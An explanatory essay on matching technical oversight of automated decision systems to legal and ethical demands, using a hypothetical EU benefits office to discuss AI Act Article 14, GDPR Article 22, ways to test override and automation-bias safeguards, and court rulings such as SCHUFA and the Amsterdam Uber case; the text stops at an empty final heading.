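# Matching Technical Oversight of AI to the Demands of Law and Ethics

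## What technical oversight does and what law and ethics ask of it

Technical oversight is the engineering methods people use to watch, limit, correct or stop an AI system. Human oversight is the work of the people assigned to watch the system and intervene when it is about to do harm. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can step in. The two depend on each other. For instance, a person cannot stop a system that has no stop control.

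Most legal interest is in decisions that officials, doctors and loan officers used to make alone and that software now makes or prepares, such as who gets a benefit, a diagnosis, a job interview or a loan. The software need not be AI, since a program that follows fixed rules can also refuse a claim. The EDPS briefing covers both rule-based programs and trained models.

In a hypothetical example, a city benefits office in the European Union uses a model bought from a software company. The model compares each application with the eligibility rules and proposes to grant or refuse it. In a typical month it proposes 1,000 refusals, of which 850 are right and 150 are wrong because the applicant was entitled to the money. Nobody in the office knows in advance which 150 are wrong. The staff have about 33 hours a month to review refusals, or just under two minutes a case if they review them all. In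 that time they can read a summary and click a button, but they can't call an employer about a missing payslip.

### The engineering methods

The office could use any of the usual methods, and real arrangements tend to combine several. An approval step holds a proposed refusal until a member of staff approves it. Override and stop controls let a person reverse a single output or shut down the system. A machine monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that checks another system's outputs, actions or reasoning and flags the doubtful ones. Logs record the system's inputs and outputs and what staff did in response. Explanations give some account of why the model produced a particular output.

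Limits set in advance restrict what the system may do, for example by barring it from proposing a refusal while documents are missing. They matter a great deal for AI agents, which take many actions on their own to pursue a goal, because requiring a person to approve every action would slow the agent to a human pace.

A welfare office is the textbook case for one combination of these methods. The EDPS recommends that an automated eligibility system detect files that do not fit its criteria, such as those where income records conflict with the declared income, then alert staff and, where necessary, hand the case over. It also recommends confidence scores, which show the reviewer how reliable the system's output is likely to be. Engineers have to build the handover deliberately, because a system without one may register high uncertainty about a file and still process it. The handover helps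 only with files on which the model is uncertain, and some of the 150 wrong refusals will be cases in which its confidence was high.

### Accountability, contestability and meaningful human control

Law and ethics set requirements in other terms, such as accountability. Accountability is a relation in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. People who have lost a benefit want somebody to answer for the decision, and being told "the system decided" doesn't give them that. Accountability also matters because an organisation that never has to explain its mistakes has little reason to fix them.

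Contestability means that the person a decision is about, called the decision subject, can challenge it and have it reversed if it is wrong. Every way of deciding thousands of cases produces errors, and applicants often know things that are not in their files. A rejected applicant may be the only person with both the knowledge and the motive to find the mistake.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and philosophers and engineers have since applied it to other machines. It requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its conduct be traceable to a person fit to answer for it. The control must be "meaningful" because people can be involved with a system without being able to influence what it does. The EDPS briefing gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, which used an algorithm to standardise school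 grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and students from disadvantaged backgrounds fared worse than others. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but was met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

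Ofqual's experts could see the results but had no authority to change them. More expertise or a better screen would not have fixed this. The EDPS also warns against the opposite abuse, in which an organisation adds a person to the process mainly to have someone else to blame.

### The legal rules as they stand in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans the worst uses and places few duties on most systems. Its human oversight requirements apply to high-risk systems, the level just below the banned uses.

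A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery. It can also be high-risk as a stand-alone system in a field listed in Annex III of the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's note, says these fields include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. The benefits model falls under access to essential public services. A provider may treat a system in a listed field as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights and the provider documents that assessment first. A model that recommends refusing people income support is unlikely to qualify for this exception.

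The Act divides oversight duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider is whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service, here the software company. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, here the city. A city that built its own model would be both. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and deployers must assign suitable people to do it. The quality of a review in the benefits office therefore depends on both parties, because the company designs the screen on which staff review a refusal and the city decides that they get two minutes to look at it.

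None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawyers know as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and moved the dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, confirmed on 29 July that the amendments were in force, with four days to spare. The new timetable is this:

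| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone system in an Annex III field | 2 December 2027 |
| System in a product under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| System for public authorities, already in service when its duties begin and not significantly redesigned since | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

According to the recitals, the delay happened because the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were late, as were the national bodies meant to assess providers.

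Under the rule in the bottom row of the table, the city in the example has until August 2030 to comply if it puts its model into service before December 2027 and does not significantly change the design. A private company in the same position would have no deadline until it made such a change. A related duty on AI literacy already applies, though the same regulation softened it. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, whereas before they had to ensure that it was sufficient.

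For now, the more important EU rule for the office is an older one, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with exceptions, such as contractual necessity or the person's explicit consent. A public office is more likely to rely on another exception, which applies when a statute authorises the automated decision and lays down safeguards.

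The word "solely" matters because staff can have the final say and still follow the system's output. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS treats this as a case of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. It recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's suggestions, the organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions and organise its oversight accordingly. The briefing offers this as good practice and disclaims any legal interpretation. The benefits office faces a similar risk, since a clerk with two minutes per file might approve all 1,000 refusals the model proposed.

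Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a second package of amendments, separate from the one on the AI Act, some of which would make automated decisions easier. Member states resisted parts of it. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in March by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a first compromise text that no longer weakened Article 22. A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026), dated May, again described Article 22 as a right of the individual. It kept a narrower clarification that, when a decision is necessary for a contract, the fact that a human could have made it would not by itself stop an organisation from automating it. This would make little difference to a benefits office, because it does not refuse people under a contract.

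The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions can start only once the European Parliament has its own position. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Parliament expects to have one in February. The present Article 22 remains in force until those talks produce a law.

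The United Kingdom has already loosened its version of the same rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, those safeguards must let people make representations, obtain meaningful human intervention and challenge the decision. The British approach lets machines decide in many more cases and relies more on people's ability to contest those decisions, so their protection depends on whether they can get a human to intervene in practice.

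Colorado has also changed course. Its AI Act of 2024, which would have regulated high-risk systems somewhat as the EU does, will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it starts on 1 January 2027, although in May a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still have delayed it. The statute covers technology that "materially influence[s]" consequential decisions about consumers. On its face this is broader than "solely automated", and it seems to cover an arrangement like Durham's, in which a score influences a person's decision.

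The law's reach is broad, but the rights it grants are modest. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, says they include rights to disclosure, to correction of inaccurate personal data and, in some cases, to human review. Many industries are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so people cannot sue a company that wrongly denies them a review.

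### Rates and persons

Engineers mostly judge oversight by rates over many cases. Suppose the benefits office adds a machine monitor that finds 100 of the 150 wrong refusals each month in time for staff to correct them. Wrong refusals fall by two thirds, and 100 households get money they would otherwise have lacked. That gain matters, but nothing has improved for the other 50 applicants. Each is owed a benefit under the rules, and the office's average performance has no bearing on whether it decided that applicant's case correctly.

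According to the European Commission, people often cannot find out why an AI system produced a particular result. This makes it hard to assess whether the system unfairly disadvantaged someone, for instance in an application for a public benefit. The Commission gives this as a reason for having the AI Act.

A fair procedure can also leave more errors uncorrected than technical oversight does. The office could drop the monitor and instead send every rejected applicant a letter that gives reasons, names a responsible official and offers a fair appeal. If one in ten of the 150 wrongly refused applicants appealed and won, 15 people would get their money and 135 would not. The office would have offered all of them a proper procedure, but it would be withholding benefits from more people than it did with the monitor.

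Accuracy rates also don't determine who has the authority to decide. Suppose the monitor is better than the caseworkers at spotting wrong refusals. The law gave the power to refuse a claim to a public authority acting through its officials, and a good test score does not transfer that power to the software or the company that sold it. Whether the legislature should transfer it is a legitimate political question that engineers cannot answer by measuring accuracy.

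The two kinds of work overlap. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate as well as open to human oversight, and the EDPS calls human oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, which someone would have to measure over many cases. Engineering tools such as logs and explanations can concern a single file. In the benefits office, both kinds of work draw on the same 33 hours. A half-hour conversation with one applicant uses the time staff would need for fifteen other files at two minutes each.

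## Turning a legal or ethical demand into a test

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. An inspector who visits the benefits office can judge this only indirectly, from a screen, a training record, a log, or the clerks' results on a set of test files. Somebody has to decide which of these count as evidence that the office meets the requirement, and what result would show that it doesn't.

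Turning a demand into a test means choosing a design feature that makes compliance possible, a measurement of whether the feature works, a passing threshold, and evidence that an outsider can check. The same procedure works for ethical demands that are not in any statute. An office that wants someone to be accountable for every refusal could pick 20 refusals at random and check whether it can name the responsible official for each within a day.

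### The five abilities in Article 14

Under Article 14(4), the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this summer's amendments did not change the wording of Article 14.

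Article 14 only requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do these five things. A software company can therefore comply even if the clerks in one office are careless, as long as it gave them what a careful clerk would need. The article also sets no pass mark for any of the five abilities. Its one number concerns remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and migration. Article 15, by contrast, requires providers to declare the model's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

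The benefits office and its supplier could fill the gaps as follows. The thresholds are illustrative, and another office could defend different ones.

| Ability | Design feature | Measurement | Threshold | Evidence for an inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Review screen lists the kinds of file the model most often gets wrong | Clerks sort 20 files by whether the model is reliable on them | 16 of 20 right before a clerk reviews real cases | Test files, dated scores, the provider's error figures |
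| Stay aware of automation bias | On some files the screen hides the proposal until the clerk has recorded a view | Share of entitled applicants whom clerks refuse, with a wrong proposal visible and with it hidden | Gap of less than 20 percentage points | Raw results for both conditions |
| Interpret the output | Each proposal shows the rule and the figure it turned on | Clerks explain 20 proposals, and a colleague checks the answers against the files | 18 of 20 right | Answers and marking |
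| Disregard, override or reverse | Rejecting a proposal is as easy as approving it | Whether refusals that clerks know to be wrong end in payment | All 60 test files | Log of each file from click to payment order |
| Stop the system | A stop control sends all open files to a manual queue | Time from an unannounced order to a full halt | Five minutes, with no refusal letters sent afterwards | Records of the drill |

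A clerk can learn that the model does badly on, say, self-employed people with irregular income without knowing how it works. The understanding test therefore uses files rather than a quiz about machine learning. The material for the test should already exist, since Article 13 obliges the company to describe known circumstances that affect accuracy.

On automation bias, the Act mentions only awareness, which is easy to certify with a half-hour course. But a clerk who knows about automation bias can still approve every refusal on the screen, so the test in the table measures behaviour. The test needs the files with hidden proposals because clerks also make mistakes when they work alone, which can't be due to deference to a machine.

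Clerks can misinterpret a proposal because the explanation they are shown is wrong. If the screen gives high income as the reason for a refusal that was actually based on a missing document, a clerk who repeats that reason has not understood the refusal. The company can check for this by changing the income figure in a test file and seeing whether the proposal changes.

Finally, the stop control must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", and what is safe depends on the work. A surgical robot should not freeze halfway through a cut. Switching off the benefits model leaves applicants without a decision and perhaps without money, so its safe state has to include staff who can process applications by hand.

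Engineering tools support some of the five abilities more than others. The appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight*, a guide for engineers, notes that almost all the practices it presents help people monitor a system. According to the guide, automation can mostly just collect metrics and supporting information, while people still have to interpret, decide and intervene.

### The deployer's duty to assign the right people

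Article 26(2) requires the city to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The tests of understanding and interpretation in the table give some evidence of competence, but authority needs other evidence. Ofqual's external advisers, for example, would have scored well on competence but had no authority. Evidence of authority could include a written delegation that lets a clerk reverse a refusal without a supervisor's signature. An inspector would also want to know what happened to clerks who used that power.

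Support includes time, but Article 26(3) of the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so no provision expressly forbids giving a clerk two minutes per file. The software company's instructions for use must describe the oversight measures, and the city must use the system in line with those instructions. If they state that a proper review takes ten minutes, the city will find two minutes hard to defend. It would then need more staff, because 33 hours covers only about 200 files at ten minutes each. However, a supplier that wants to sell to busy offices has a reason to leave the figure out.

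### Checklists and tests with real overseers

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with empirical tests of overseers at work. Their sample checklist items closely follow Article 14: the overseer has been told about the tendency to overtrust AI, the training was adequate, and there is a stop button.

The benefits office could tick all three in an afternoon while its clerks went on approving all 1,000 refusals. Checklists are still worth having because they take little effort, expose an office that has no stop control at all, and suit facts such as whether a clerk holds a written delegation. But as Langer and colleagues point out, one could keep adding items about the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift, and it is unclear how often to go through the list again.

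In an empirical test, real overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect and correct bad outputs. Researchers can also compare designs, such as two kinds of explanation. These tests require people who know how to run user studies. The results may not carry over to another office, and can become outdated when the model is updated or the staff changes.

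The staff time needed for testing is easy to underestimate. Suppose that clerks who cannot see the model's proposal wrongly refuse 30% of the entitled applicants in the automation bias test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35% when a wrong proposal is visible, at the usual 5% significance level, the office needs roughly 1,400 test files in each condition. At two minutes a file, that takes more than 90 hours, or nearly three months of all the time the staff have for reviews. Detecting a rise to 50% takes only about 90 files in each condition, or six hours. Both figures leave out the correct refusals that the office would have to mix in so that clerks could not pass by rejecting every proposal. The 20-point threshold in the table is lenient because staff time is limited. A supplier with many customers could pool their results and look for smaller effects.

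Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. But the office with three ticks and 1,000 approvals would get no empirical test under that rule, because its checklist results are clear. It seems better to decide when to test based on how much harm an uncorrected error would do, which would make income support an early candidate.

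Neither method can determine what result is good enough. Suppose a test shows that clerks catch 60 of the 150 wrong refusals and let 90 through. That is 40% fewer than if the model were used unreviewed. But if caseworkers without any model used to wrongly refuse 70 people a month, the new arrangement is worse than the one it replaced. And if the standard is that nobody entitled to income support should go without it, both arrangements fail. Choosing among these comparisons requires a judgement about what the office owes applicants, which further measurement cannot settle.

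The benefits office can tell which refusals are wrong because eligibility rules usually determine the answer, but recruiters often can't tell who the best applicant was. Fairness is even harder to judge. Langer and colleagues note that it has several definitions, which no system can satisfy all at once. They also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. A partial remedy is to write down the threshold, and the reason for it, before running the test.

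### What recent mappings check

Researchers have begun to publish lists that connect the Act's requirements to specific checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides these checks into controls, which concern processes and documents, and tests, which empirically evaluate how a system behaves. Five of its seven methods for technical robustness are tests, including stress tests and simulated attacks, but all seven for human oversight are controls. One of these controls is to assess whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, which seems better suited to an experiment.

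Three of the other oversight methods concern users' consent, preferences and ability to opt out. The list includes them because Buscemi and colleagues organised the Act's duties around older EU ethics guidelines, which put human agency and oversight under one heading. These three methods don't help a clerk catch a wrong refusal, and none of the seven methods mentions automation bias. Buscemi and colleagues don't claim that their mapping is exhaustive, so an inspector could add the missing tests.

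Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) go into far more detail in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. The academics among them worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a toolkit for recruitment software built on another company's language model. The toolkit breaks the provider's duties into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions, 40 of which concern Article 14. Some of these 40 would be useful in any office, such as what happens to files already processed when somebody stops the system, and how the organisation handles disagreement when more than one person reviews a case. Another concerns explanations generated by a third-party model, which may be unreliable.

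The toolkit has developers state and justify a threshold for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its questions on human oversight do not cover the share of bad recommendations that recruiters catch. A provider could answer all 40 honestly without ever watching a recruiter use the product.

Some providers will struggle to answer even the existing questions. Punzi and colleagues explain that a supplier of a general-purpose model need only give high-level information to the businesses that build on it, and can withhold trade secrets. The business that sells the recruitment software is still legally responsible for showing that it complies. If the city's supplier built the benefits model on another firm's language model, it may be unable to explain why the benefits model does badly on certain files, even if it is willing to.

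### Where the European standards stand

European standards could supply some of the missing tests. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes harmonised standards as technical specifications that translate legal requirements, written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request. Providers don't have to use them. But once the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the Official Journal, a system that complies with it has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must treat the system as meeting the corresponding legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise.

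The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards body, DIN, published it on 7 August 2026 as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and held an enquiry on it until 7 October. The logging standard in the same series, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) carries a warning that it may change without notice. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that an international counterpart to the logging standard had reached its final draft. A Council of the EU document shows that the standards bodies' original deadline of April 2025 was later moved to August 2026.

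A standard on quality management, EN 18286:2026, is further along. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that it became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission's decision on it appeared in the Official Journal. The standard covers how a provider runs its organisation, so the software company won't find guidance in it on designing a review screen.

The oversight draft has clauses on how quickly people must be able to react, on overload, and on separate functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. It also treats testing for automation bias separately from awareness of it. If that clause stays in the final version, the standard will cover something the December 2025 mapping leaves out.

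Even then, complying with the standard would give the software company only a presumption that its product meets the parts of Article 14 that the standard covers. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British entry for the same draft, describes it as not specific to any sector and intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The city would still have to show that it assigned competent people and gave them enough time. The presumption also would not show that any particular refusal was right.

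Because these documents carry legal weight, it matters who writes them and who can read them. The joint technical committee that drafts them includes experts from industry, academia and civil society, but DIN charges at least €105.20 for the oversight draft. On 27 November the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If the committee ends up deciding what counts as adequate oversight of a benefits decision, claimants have as much reason as software companies to follow its work.

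### Testing the power to override

The office can turn a requirement into a test without waiting for the standard. For example, an overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation". For the office, this means that a clerk who concludes that a proposed refusal is wrong can get the applicant paid. Testing whether clerks notice the error requires separate experiments.

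The company puts a reject button beside the approve button, makes them the same size and preselects neither. A clerk who rejects a proposal picks a reason from a short list, and the software works out the award. The clerk can also reverse a refusal after the letter has gone out.

To test this, the office feeds 60 fictitious applications into the ordinary queue over a month. Each includes a note to the clerk that the proposed refusal is wrong, so the test does not depend on anyone's skill at spotting errors. In some, the refusal letter has already gone out. Testers follow every file from the click to the payment order, which they cancel before any money is sent.

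The system passes if all 60 files lead to a payment order. If overrides failed 5% of the time, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or a little under 5%. Passing is therefore decent evidence that the true failure rate is below 5%. Ten files would provide little evidence, because a system with a 5% failure rate would pass about 60% of the time.

Suppose 57 files succeed and three fail because an overnight update copies the model's original decision back into the payment system. A checklist would have missed this fault, since the button exists and the screen confirms the click. The company fixes the update, and the office runs all 60 files again.

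The testers also find that each override takes ten minutes. Clerks who spotted all 150 wrong refusals in a month would spend 1,500 minutes correcting them. The office has 1,980 minutes for all reviews, which would leave 480 for the other 850 files, or 34 seconds each. Clerks would then have a strong incentive to click approve. If the company can cut an override to four minutes, the other files get about 97 seconds each. The office therefore adds a second threshold, an average of no more than four minutes per override.

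An inspector would want to see the test plan, dated before the test began, with both thresholds and the reasons for them. The file should also contain the logs, the timings, the record of the failed first run, and the written delegation to clerks, which is relevant under Article 26(2). A sample of real overrides from the past three months would help the inspector check whether supervisors had quietly undone them.

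### What a fixed number leaves out

After passing the test, the office will want to keep monitoring reviews, and the override rate is the easiest figure to track. Standard Intelligence, in a practitioner guide to monitoring, recommends alerts when the rate is either too low, which may indicate automation bias, or too high, which may mean the model is performing badly. The rate is a sensible alarm but would be a poor target. The model is wrong in 15% of its proposed refusals, so a manager might tell clerks to override 15%. A clerk who overrode 150 of 1,000 proposed refusals at random would hit the target exactly, and an inspector who saw only the rate could not tell this from a perfect review. On average, the clerk would correct about 22 wrong refusals and award benefits to about 128 people who were not entitled to them.

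"Effective" is much harder to game because it has no fixed value. A lawyer for a rejected applicant can argue that a two-minute review was not effective even though the office passed every test it set itself. If the law defined effectiveness as a score, the lawyer would lose that argument once the office showed it had reached the score. The word also lets the requirement vary with the stakes, and Article 14(3) ties oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace this flexibility to a 2020 Commission white paper, which made the intensity of oversight depend on a system's use and its effects on people.

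Much of the burden of this flexibility falls on small organisations. Langer and colleagues observe that those without a compliance department may hold back from using AI because they cannot tell what the law requires. A careless office can also use the vagueness to defend itself. A numerical threshold that creates a presumption of compliance is a reasonable compromise, since it gives organisations a definite target and still lets others show that it missed something. The benefits office can treat its own thresholds in the same way. If an appeal reveals that clerks cannot override refusals of joint claims by couples, and none of the 60 test files was a joint claim, the office should add some and run the test again.

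## Choosing where the human stands in the process

The override test assumes that a clerk sees each proposed refusal before it takes effect. The office could instead send refusals out automatically and let clerks stop the doubtful ones, or have them check a sample at the end of the month. People call all three arrangements "human in the loop", but they differ in what happens to an applicant when the clerk is busy, and one may be lawful where another is not.

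### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the positions by the human's causal role. A human is *in* the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and *on* the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. An office can tell which it has by considering what would happen if every clerk stayed at home for a week. If no refusals would go out, the clerks are in the loop. If refusals would go out as usual, the clerks are on the loop only if they have the power to intervene. Ofqual's advisers had no such power, so they were neither in nor on the loop.

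A required sign-off and a veto window can look the same on screen, with a clerk seeing a proposed refusal letter, an approve button and a reject button. With a sign-off, the letter is not sent until the clerk approves it. With a veto window, it goes out on Friday at five unless the clerk has rejected it, so the approve button has no effect. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role differs in kind between the two arrangements, even though an influential scale of automation places them on neighbouring levels.

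When clerks fall behind, a sign-off requirement creates a queue, and the office will hear about it from the people who are waiting. With a veto window, letters go out unread, and the office may never find out. A sign-off also leaves a named approval for every refusal, although a careless clerk can approve refusals very quickly. Under a veto window, the log may show no difference between a refusal that a clerk studied and accepted and one that no clerk opened. Baum and Laux don't regard the silent clerk as idle, because a clerk who is really watching would have stopped a bad refusal. But an outsider needs some evidence that the clerk was watching.

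People on the loop can act at different times. In synchronous oversight, they can intervene before an output takes effect, for example by reviewing a week's letters in one batch before posting them. A monthly audit is asynchronous oversight, in which staff review past decisions and adjust the system for future cases. They can reopen wrong refusals, but those applicants will have gone without money in the meantime. People can also set limits before the system runs and revise them after inspecting the results, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight.

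The classification depends on which process is being examined. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is a gate for the lane change and a switch for the route, and can influence the braking only by adjusting its settings beforehand. Similarly, the benefits model could have a gate on refusals and still mark an application as incomplete without human approval. An applicant whose file stays incomplete gets neither money nor a decision, so an inspector should ask about every path a file can take.

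### What Article 22 and Article 14 ask

Article 22(1) of the GDPR asks whether a decision was "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux note that this reads naturally as a demand for a gate. Article 14 of the AI Act asks whether people can effectively oversee the system. In their view this calls for a switch, along with someone who is prepared and able to use it. An arrangement can satisfy one article and fail the other:

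| Arrangement in the benefits office | Is a refusal "solely" automated? | Can the oversight be effective? |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk must approve each refusal | No, provided the clerk really considers it | Only if clerks have the time and skill to find errors |
| Refusals go out unless a clerk stops them | Yes for files no clerk considered, arguable for the rest | Yes, if clerks watch closely and can act in time |
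| Clerks audit refusals afterwards | Yes | Mainly for future applicants |
| Staff set limits in advance and revise them | Yes | Only for errors that somebody foresees or later notices |

A clerk who approves everything satisfies the wording of Article 22 without reducing any risk. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-run switch may protect people better than the gate Article 22 seems to require. But if a refusal is solely automated, the office needs a statutory basis or another exception.

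Baum and Laux also hold that human oversight is by definition a role outside the decision process, even when the same person also has a role inside it. This definition fits Article 14 imperfectly, since the article's two-person rule for remote biometric matches is a gate. Baum and Laux say they are not interpreting the Act's terms, so the rule doesn't refute their definition. But a provider shouldn't conclude from it that a gate can never be part of complying with Article 14.

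The AI Act's duty is also narrower than the everyday meaning of oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists many forms of human involvement, including approval, monitoring, stop buttons and re-examination after a complaint. The Act's oversight duty covers only some of them, because it concerns people who can intervene while the system is in use. On that reading, an appeal heard three months later does not count towards it.

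### Scores that others rely on

A score can be an automated decision even if someone at another organisation makes the final decision. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the CJEU, that lawyers usually call SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

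The court held that Article 22(1) applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically, which met the second condition. On the third, the court relied on the German court's finding that banks drew "strongly" on the score and refused a loan in almost all cases where it was too low. The score was therefore already an automated decision, which the GDPR prohibits unless an exception applies. The prohibition binds the agency even if the applicant does not invoke it.

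The court treated SCHUFA's scoring as the automated decision. It used the banks' heavy reliance on the score to show how much the score affected people, and did not say that such reliance makes a human decision solely automated. One practical reason for locating the decision at SCHUFA was that, if the score were only preparation for a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

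Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, stresses that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. If banks had often lent to people with low scores, the same calculation might have fallen outside Article 22.

The benefits office differs because the city both runs the model and issues the refusals. The court emphasised that SCHUFA involved three parties, so its reasoning may not apply here. Still, if clerks approved 990 of every 1,000 proposed refusals when only 850 were right, a lawyer could plausibly argue that the model's proposal was the real decision. DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, a legal news item, reports that on the day of the judgment Hamburg's data protection commissioner drew a parallel between credit agencies and AI systems that prepare decisions.

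### Token human involvement

*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) cites European guidelines under which a decision stops being solely automated only if a person's involvement is more than symbolic and that person has the authority and competence to change the decision. This narrows the gap that Baum and Laux see between the two laws, since a clerk who approves everything unread would not meet the guidelines, even though such approval seems to satisfy the wording of Article 22.

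A Dutch case about Uber depended on whether humans had meaningfully intervened in the decisions to deactivate four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's software searched for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two employees on a risk team then had to agree before an account was deactivated. According to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, the first court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

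In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, another law firm's summary, says that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence Uber had contacted those three drivers. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, reports that the court found the reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had interviewed the fourth driver in person before deactivating him, and the court accepted that a human had really been involved in that decision.

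Two reviewers and a written protocol were not enough, because Uber could not show what the reviewers had contributed. The ruling doesn't make interviews compulsory, but it should worry the benefits office, where a clerk with two minutes cannot phone an applicant and a click on "approve" leaves no record of what the clerk considered. The office could require a typed reason for each approval, but hurried clerks would soon paste the same reason every time.

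Management can also reduce a reviewer's authority to a formality. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's employment services used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, each with a different level of support. Advisers had the authority to override the result, but they had too much work and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices, but their targets rewarded them for the number they issued.

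Article 22A of the UK GDPR puts the test into statute, defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. In the UK, an organisation that fails the test usually only has to provide safeguards for the person affected, whereas in the EU it breaks the law unless an exception applies. The EU's pending amendment mainly concerns contracts, so the guidelines and rulings remain the best guide to what "solely" means.

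These rules give organisations a mixed incentive. Metikoš criticises the Amsterdam court for limiting the right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. On the court's reading, an organisation that adds a genuine human approval step no longer owes people that information, even if the algorithm still does most of the assessment.

### Oversight in layers

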